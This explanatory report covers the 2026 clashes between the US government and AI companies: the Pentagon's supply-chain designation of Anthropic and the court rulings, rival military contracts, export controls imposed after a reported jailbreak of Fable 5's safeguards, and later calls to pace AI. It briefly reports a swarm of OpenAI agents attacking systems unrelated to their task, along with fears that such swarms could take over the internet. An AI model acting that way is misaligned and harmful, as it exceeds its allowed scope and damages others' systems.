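Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out.

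Hegseth then ordered the designation in a post on X. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have applied to Amazon, which sells cloud computing to the Pentagon and is one of Anthropic's main investors and suppliers.

The formal notices reached Anthropic on 4 March. No American company had publicly received such a designation before, according to CTV News' *Anthropic vows court fight in Pentagon row*. Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo, written one business day after Hegseth's post. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that the company had negotiated "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press" and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had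 already told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

On 4 March, Michael also emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security.

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, hours after Hegseth's post. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Anthropic had just lost its contract for defending the first two limits. OpenAI claimed its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's.

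The contract language OpenAI published begins by allowing the Pentagon to use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". The limits that follow mostly refer to existing law and policy. Critics argued that this made OpenAI's limits weaker than Anthropic's, which applied even to lawful uses.

| Subject | Anthropic's limit | OpenAI's terms, 27 February | OpenAI's amendment, 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
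| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with listed laws | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data bought commercially |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, OpenAI's own filters and cleared staff | Intelligence agencies such as the NSA need a separate agreement |

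The amendment addressed the most obvious gap. Under the first version, an agency could have argued that analysing location data bought from a broker was lawful and therefore allowed. The new text prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans with such data. The prohibition still depends on intent, so it may not cover an analyst who searches foreign communications and collects many Americans' messages in the process.

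The weapons clause did not change. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it does not ban such weapons outright, and a defense secretary can rewrite it. OpenAI responded that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. However, the published clauses specify a dated version only for the weapons directive.

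OpenAI's stronger defence was that it would run its models only in the cloud, with filters it controls and can update, and keep its engineers and safety researchers involved. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which the contract does not allow. Running only in the cloud makes some uses impractical, but a drone with a reliable data link could in principle take instructions from a model in a data centre.

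Anthropic's written limits were therefore stricter, while OpenAI had better means of detecting violations. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its filters, but its contract permits the Pentagon all lawful uses. It is unclear from the published extracts which would prevail if the filters blocked something the Pentagon considers lawful.

This arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Michael had warned about a vendor interfering with its model during operations. Anthropic could not do this once Claude was installed, whereas OpenAI can update filters on a running system and so has more control than Anthropic had. OpenAI opposed the designation and said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms.

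### Google and xAI

Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil when Hegseth announced the platform in December 2025, and he said in January that xAI's Grok would join it. In February, days before Anthropic's deadline, xAI agreed to let the Pentagon use Grok on classified systems for all lawful purposes, according to press reports.

Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April that permitted the use of its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly stated that the AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no power to veto lawful decisions. If the reports are accurate, Google settled for a statement of intent where Anthropic had wanted a prohibition. Google had removed its pledge against weapons work more than a year earlier, so the contract did not require another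 public reversal.

### Amodei's memo to staff

On 4 March The Information published a memo that Amodei had sent to employees on 27 February. He called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. He wrote that the administration was hostile to Anthropic because the company had supported AI regulation, kept to its limits and not supported Trump. He reportedly complained in particular that, unlike OpenAI's leaders, Anthropic had not donated to the president or offered him "dictator-style praise".

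Amodei (2026) apologized the next day for the tone of the memo in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. He said he had written it within hours of the announcements, on a difficult day, and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He also called it an out-of-date assessment, but did not address the claim about donations.

The memo is one party's account, written in anger about a rival, and Amodei had no direct knowledge of officials' motives. The timing gives his account some support. OpenAI, whose president had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., got a contract that mentioned the same two subjects on the day Anthropic lost its own. But OpenAI had also accepted the words "all lawful purposes", which Hegseth had demanded from every supplier and Anthropic had refused for months. Because the companies differed in both their political donations and the terms they accepted,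 their treatment cannot show that money made the difference.

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the 2018 law sends such disputes directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

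| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | Blocked on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Upheld, 25 September |

The San Francisco case also covered Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. Judge Rita Lin suspended both, along with the § 3252 designation, on 26 March. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from lawfully changing suppliers. Civilian agencies could use Claude again, but the other designation still kept Anthropic out of Pentagon work.

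### The August ruling of unlawful retaliation

Lin decided most of the case in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government could still win by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

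Lin found direct evidence of motive in Hegseth's attack on the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and in Michael's complaints about the press. The government replied that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the risk would have been the same if the company had said nothing in public. Lin pointed out that the two limits had been in place for two years, while officials praised Claude and granted security clearances. Nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

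The evidence from the timing is mixed. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and said he would carry it out if Anthropic did not sign, which looks like a hard bargaining tactic. But newspapers had already covered the dispute for weeks. Lin's finding is easier to accept for the broadest measures. Replacing Claude at the Pentagon did not require stopping the housing finance regulator from using it or forbidding contractors from buying it for unrelated work. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings.

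Lin also ruled that the designation did not fit § 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She read the law as covering hidden attacks, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. Hegseth had failed to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, and the required risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence. The government gave Anthropic no chance to respond before punishing it, which violated the company's right to due process.

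That chance might have corrected a basic error in Michael's declaration of 17 March, which said Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic submitted technical evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not reach a model once it was installed. A week later Michael argued instead that Anthropic might hide flaws in a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage, since they were discussing with Anthropic how to use its Mythos model.

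The judge rejected one of Anthropic's main claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and dismissed the case against agencies that had taken no part. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

### The appeals court's decision for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court supervision of how the military obtains AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States had been at war with Iran since 28 February. The court still accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, and promised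 to move quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, suggested that AI's unpredictability and a lack of trust in the vendor might be enough to justify the decision. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description could apply to any large language model, so the argument against Anthropic in particular had to depend mainly on a lack of trust in the company.

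Katsas wrote the 2–1 decision of 25 September, which Rao joined and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from. He held that the Pentagon had ample support for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk of the kind the 2018 law covers. He also held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job. The majority found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused contract terms, not because of what the company said.

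The two rulings are partly compatible because the laws differ. The 2011 provision requires an "adversary", while the 2018 one covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. An American company with no hostile intent fits the 2018 provision more easily. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for basing key parts of its reading on a dictionary and argues that Congress had different threats in mind. On free speech, however, the courts looked at the same posts by Hegseth and reached opposite conclusions about his motive.

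On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the decision would give the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad intent. It also objected that Hegseth had skipped the required notice by citing urgency in a single sentence, and that the majority had excused this as harmless. Anthropic argued that it had therefore received less protection than groups accused of being foreign terrorist organizations.

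By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings.

### Whether a vendor may limit lawful military use

The government's best argument is about authority more than sabotage. Congress and the president decide what the military may do, and voters can remove them. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. People could die if an officer defending a ship had to wait for a company's permission.

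Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) makes a more careful version of this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. He worries about the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of an essential tool keeps control over some of its lawful uses. Commanders might plan a mission that relies on the tool and then discover that lawyers disagree about whether the mission counts as "autonomous".

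Amodei agreed that operational decisions belong to the military, and said his two exceptions concerned broad categories of use. A supplier also knows things about its product that a buyer may not, so a company that thinks its model is too unreliable to fire weapons has a reason to say so in the contract. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Zvi Mowshowitz described "all lawful use" as highly unusual contract language and noted that Anthropic was willing to continue under its existing contract or let the Pentagon end it.

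That willingness weakens the case for the designation. The Pentagon had good reasons to want a supplier without these limits, but it could have ended the contract and found one without warning other companies away from Anthropic. Lin and Thayer both accept that the government may choose its suppliers, but how far it may go to penalize one it has rejected remains in dispute.

### What each side lost and gained

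The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 2 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in October 2025, but Anthropic estimated that the government's full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about the government's actions, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. 1789 Capital, an investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned a planned investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

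Most of the feared losses did not happen. The government cited reports from April and June of Anthropic's growing revenue to argue that the company's reputation had not suffered. Lin gave these reports little weight because her injunction was already in force when they appeared. The public reaction also helped Anthropic. Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store the weekend after Trump's order, while many people deleted ChatGPT to protest OpenAI's deal.

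OpenAI gained access to classified work but faced criticism from its own staff. Altman admitted the company had rushed the agreement. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned in March, saying surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation. Before the deadline, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter asking their leaders to hold to the same limits as Anthropic. Some later supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity. The opening pages of the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) list 15 outside briefs for Anthropic, including one from 149 former judges, and only Thayer's for the government.

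The Pentagon got the contract terms it wanted from the other suppliers, and its court victory in September gave it more leverage over any company that might refuse in future. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened what could count as a supply-chain risk and left contractors more uncertain. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

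The military had to replace Claude while using it in a war. The Pentagon's chief information officer had given its offices 180 days to remove the model, and the department said in September that it had finished, including in Maven, the targeting and intelligence system that Palantir runs. Anthropic had offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition.

Anthropic's refusal is some of the better evidence in this period that a company's stated beliefs affected its conduct. It kept the two limits after Hegseth had told it the consequences of refusing, and before it could know that a court would protect most of its business or that customers would reward it. A company considering only its commercial interests would probably have accepted something like OpenAI's wording, which Michael seemed ready to sign with Anthropic as late as 4 March.

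## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models and the reconciliation that followed

While the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems in the spring of 2026, other parts of the government wanted more of Anthropic's technology. They were most interested in Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Since April, Anthropic had supplied it only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing. Officials who had spent a year belittling safety tests began asking for them, and by the end of June neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could make its newest model generally available without the government's agreement.

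### How Mythos changed the administration's policy

The government's policies soon contradicted each other. Some officials were phasing out Anthropic's products while others were trying to get Mythos to more agencies, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it to look for flaws in Microsoft's software, according to Platformer. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. It cited security but also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both those companies and the government, which Anthropic denied.

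Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was one of the first officials to warn about Mythos. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* reports that he worked with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to resume contact with Anthropic, and later helped finish an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was also holding technical meetings with companies, and he clashed with Bessent. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not treating the problem urgently enough, according to Axios.

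In May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, early access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. Trump hesitated to go further, and on 21 May he declined to sign an order on AI because he feared it could help China catch up, according to an Associated Press report cited in THE Journal's *White House Issues New AI Security Framework* (2026). He signed a version of the order on 2 June.

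### The voluntary review order

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a review of models with advanced hacking ability. They were to develop classified tests, and the NSA director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before it planned to share the model with other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners. Trump also told the Treasury to lead the creation of a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

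Biden's 2023 order had required companies to report the results of their own tests, while Trump's made a more demanding but voluntary request that they hand over the model itself. Trump's order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

That disclaimer covered only the new review. The Commerce Department already had separate licensing power under export-control law, and used it against Anthropic ten days later.

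### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5 fewer safeguards and supplied it only to a small number of Glasswing partners. It put Fable 5 on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat these safeguards.

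Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, then found a jailbreak, or a way around the safeguards. Bessent was the first official to hear about it, and a US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it saw that the problem needed attention.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Dario Amodei on Trump's instructions and told him that Anthropic had to solve the problem quickly and that a letter imposing export controls was on its way. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally.

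On paper, the order restricted only foreigners. A machine tool maker could comply with such an order by checking who its customers are, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it had to shut out all of them. When Amodei called back that night and pointed out that the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to the official who spoke to Axios.

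The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of export-control authority of this kind. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo (2026), members of Congress described it as a licence requirement under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a significant new application of that law to AI.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to try to show that it had already fixed the problem and was only refining the changes. CAISI and the NSA disagreed and asked for more. The White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer, Sam Corcos, also took part in the talks. On 26 June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, a group about as large as the expansion the White House had resisted in the spring. Lutnick's department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored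 Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

### What Anthropic agreed to

The company described the settlement in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had trained a new classifier that blocks the behaviour Amazon reported in more than 99 percent of cases. The cost is that Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests from programmers. It also made four promises about its future conduct:

- Designated agencies will get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the government's testers.
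- Anthropic will tell the government promptly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will share its reports on attackers before it publishes them.
- It will set up teams to work on priorities it shares with the government, and set aside computing power for government testing and research.
- It will help the government and other companies to write a voluntary security standard for frontier models.

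Most of these promises extended what Anthropic was already doing under its 2024 agreement. They also fitted its policy, since it had long asked for government testing. The company gave no figure for the computing power. It did not drop its lawsuits against the Pentagon or the two limits on military use that had started that dispute, and in the same post it called for "strong regulation" applied equally to all frontier developers.

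### A security fault or political pressure

The administration maintained that it acted because hostile users could get past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that this jailbreak gave them no new abilities. It tested several older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same flaws as Fable. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too.

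Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outside specialists agreed with it. More than 100 cybersecurity experts, led by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. SC Media quotes them as saying that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They argued that the jailbreak allowed only the kind of code review that defenders do every day.

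The way the new classifier works casts some doubt on the official account. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the older models that Anthropic found could identify the same flaws. If that finding is right, the fix did little to keep information about these flaws from an attacker. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and considered both "extraordinarily strong". But this is Anthropic's summary of their opinion, and it is hard to reconcile with the US official's statement that CAISI had found the company's first changes inadequate.

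Officials could still have reasonably worried about what else the method might unlock, because Fable 5 has the full abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards. The experts were judging only what Amazon had demonstrated, and on 12 June nobody outside Anthropic could easily tell whether the gap in the safeguards was narrow. Amazon's role also suggests that the alarm was sincere, since Amazon sells Anthropic's models to its cloud customers and stood to lose from a shutdown. But a worry about undiscovered jailbreaks would apply to any powerful model. Anthropic concedes that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to them, and it argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

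In May, while the administration was still discussing its order, some critics warned that officials might use such reviews politically, by refusing to clear models they considered "woke" or by using their consent to obtain unrelated favours, Platformer reported. Part of what happened in June fits this warning. Officials had asked Amodei to withdraw Fable voluntarily and met resistance, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government left rival models with the same weakness on sale. Afterwards, Lutnick and the official who spoke to Axios both made remarks that were about loyalty as much as software. Lutnick wrote of ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, and the official said Anthropic had eventually understood that it needed to be on the government's side.

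However, every known demand in the talks concerned security, and the government lifted the controls while Anthropic was still suing it. Most likely, officials who already distrusted Anthropic learned of a real but minor fault and reacted more severely than they would have with a company they trusted. Their treatment of OpenAI that month gives some idea of the difference.

### The hold on GPT-5.6

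In late June the White House offices of Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", and the first group had about 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026).

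OpenAI presented the limited preview as its own choice. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it said it was starting this way at the government's request, as part of its regular contact with officials, and that it did not prefer to release models like this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's specialists stayed in Washington to answer questions, and that the administration then lifted the restrictions. OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

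| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| Form | Export-control directive | Request from two White House offices |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | Nobody for two weeks, then approved US organizations (Mythos 5 only) | About 20 approved partners |
| Time until general access | 19 days after the directive | 13 days after the limited preview began |

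OpenAI still faced review even though Greg Brockman had donated to MAGA Inc. and the company had accepted the Pentagon's terms. This is evidence against the idea that officials invented the security concern to punish Anthropic. OpenAI got gentler treatment, but that could be because its model was unreleased, so holding it back took nothing away from customers, and because OpenAI agreed when officials asked.

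### Approval without a licensing law

Congress had not required companies to get permission before releasing a model, and Trump's order expressly avoided such a requirement. Officials gained that control anyway, because after 12 June every developer knew that the Commerce Department could take a product off the market within hours, without a hearing or a published standard. A White House request did not need legal force to be effective, because a company that refused risked getting the same letter from Lutnick and losing sales of a model that had cost a fortune to train.

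Altman told his staff that the government had asked, and that complying was the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible, according to The Information. His explanation suggests that OpenAI was treating the government as a regulator it needed to satisfy. The company may also have had its own reasons to agree, since a cautious launch gives defenders time to prepare, and Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in stages without being told to.

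Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the result as a system of interventions in individual companies, with few published standards. The main problem for the companies was uncertainty, since they had to judge the personalities involved as well as the policy. A formal licence would have been more burdensome on paper but would have come with criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Anthropic made this point on 12 June, saying it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases but wanted Congress to create a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. The voluntary framework of August gave the reviews a more regular form but no published rules.

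### How Anthropic repaired the relationship

Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic with a technical background, became the company's main contact with the administration during the June talks. He spoke to Lutnick and Cairncross several times over the first weekend. One person familiar with the talks told Axios that Brown could go through a model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. The same person denied that Brown had replaced Amodei. Still, reports attributed the episode partly to clashing personalities, and Brown had none of Amodei's history of public quarrels with Trump's officials.

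Anthropic had started hiring people with links to Trump well before June. Chris Liddell, who served in Trump's first administration, joined its board in February. Harrison Fields, a deputy White House press secretary until August 2025, consulted for the company, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job*. Reporters dated this work to 2025, while Anthropic dated it to 2024, and Fields said that he did not lobby for the company. Anthropic's quarterly lobbying spending rose from $180,000 in early 2024 to $1.1 million at the end of 2025, and in April 2026 it registered an employee-funded political committee to support candidates of both parties.

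In September Sihao Huang, who had led the AI team at the White House science office, became Anthropic's head of frontier compute strategy. OpenAI hired at least three former Trump officials in 2026, including Thomas Lind, who had worked on AI policy for Cairncross. Both men came from offices that had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news outlet 财联社, describes these hires. Michelle Nie Duncan, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told the outlet that AI companies had learned the value of good relations with the White House from Anthropic's troubles. She added that officials had their own reasons to move, including the companies' expected stock-market listings and the chance to shape AI policy from inside.

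Anthropic also hired from outside the Republican Party. In August it chose Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former aide to President Obama, to run its global affairs. His tasks included finding common ground with the Trump administration, according to Reuters' *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy as Trump tensions* (2026). Anthropic probably would not have chosen him if it cared only about pleasing the president.

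The company also changed how it talked about Trump. On 2 September Lutnick introduced Brown to ministers from the G20 countries at a meeting in North Carolina. "I really love Trump's post from earlier this week," Brown told them, referring to a message defending data centres as a source of prosperity. He also said Anthropic supported the White House pledge on electricity bills. In his February memo to staff, Amodei had scorned OpenAI's leaders for praising Trump. Brown's remark was mild, and the policy he praised helps any company that needs computing power, but he credited the president personally, as executives from other AI companies had done at the White House dinner a year before.

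Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to make peace with the administration. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove argues that open hostility from the administration, or the risk that officials would switch off Anthropic's models again, could have obstructed the sale. The company's positions on regulation and military use stayed the same, so fear of punishment explains the timing of Brown's new role better than a change of belief does.

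The day before Brown's appearance, an interviewer asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. "We trust Anthropic," he replied. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." Curi (2026), in *Lutnick*, called this a remarkable turnaround. Lutnick did not list what the government had asked for, but he described trust as something a company earns by complying, which is a different test from whether its models are safe.

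Amodei himself dined with Trump later that month. But Lutnick's approval did not bind the Pentagon, which kept fighting Anthropic in court.

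## The autumn 2026 appeals for limits on AI and the White House's response

Between July and December 2026, employees and then chief executives of leading AI companies asked the US government to help slow AI development. By September even Anthropic had regained access to the president. The appeals are a good test of how much influence that access gave the companies, because they were asking Trump for something he openly opposed.

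### The July letter and the September appeal

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of creating their successors.

Dario Amodei took up the letter's phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

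Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would seek an understanding with China. Anthropic committed to the first step. It could not take the second alone, and rivals that agree to hold back their products may break competition law. He wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

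Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described the four largest labs as putting safety ahead of growth after years of feuds. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang did not join them. Both had played down the danger of runaway AI, according to *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026).

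Three days after the essay appeared, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. Trump called such concerns a "hoax" and a "SICK conspiracy", and argued that the industry could not slow down and stay ahead of China, according to Barmann's *AI Leaders Powwow With Trump at White House Lunch* (2026). Amodei and Altman then asked the UN Security Council for international coordination. Trump's position was that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, as quoted in ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, was a little more open, opposing a pause but accepting a need for transparency and oversight, according to the Korean news site iNews24.

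### Amodei's dinner and the White House lunch

Trump confirmed that he would host Amodei for a private dinner at the White House on Sunday 27 September (Mion 2026, *Trump hosting Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei for private White House dinner*). Two days earlier, a federal appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Amodei declined to discuss the dinner, according to Open Magazine's *Trump to Meet AI Leaders as Amodei, Altman Call for Slower Development*, so it is unclear what he asked for.

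Trump's public position stayed the same. On the morning of 29 September, before having lunch with the people who had asked him to help slow AI down, he spoke at the launch of a government chatbot. He promised, "I will never stifle the growth of a technology" that he expected to outdo the industrial revolution.

The RSVP list for the lunch had 31 names, according to *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Johnson co-hosted, and Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent attended. Huang sat on Trump's right and Musk on his left. Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai, Satya Nadella, Jeff Bezos and Alex Karp of Palantir also came. Greg Brockman represented OpenAI while Altman gave the keynote at its developer conference. Amodei brought his co-founder Tom Brown. The White House had not invited Amodei to its technology dinner a year earlier, so Anthropic's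 access had improved.

Less is known about what the guests asked for. A chief executive who attended said Amodei raised safety concerns during the talks. Karp told reporters on his way in that the industry had to take responsibility for the dangers it knew about. Trump wanted help with local opposition to data centres, and said the companies had agreed to give more money to schools or take steps to reduce energy costs.

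Afterwards Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation. At the same press conference, Amodei said the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion.

### The accord on self-policing

Trump and six executives signed a one-page accord that day. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the executives as Amodei, Brockman, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang. Nadella attended the lunch but is not on that list.

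Each company promised to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls worked, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. The accord sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police one another because their own businesses were at stake. He also spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the accord. He planned to choose an AI czar within days, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

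This table compares Amodei's September plan with what the government had done by early December.

| Step in Amodei's plan | Government response |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside every frontier company | A voluntary promise of outside audits |
| Common standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support | No speed limits; Trump rejected new rules |
| Coordination with China | A channel for handling AI incidents, agreed during Xi Jinping's visit |

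The audits are the closest match, but Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already doing, or had already committed to, some of what they promised. An auditor who visits to check controls may also see much less than an evaluator who works in the building every day. Trump played down the agreement with China, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." The two governments had agreed on the channel before Amodei's dinner and the lunch, so it didn't result from either meeting.

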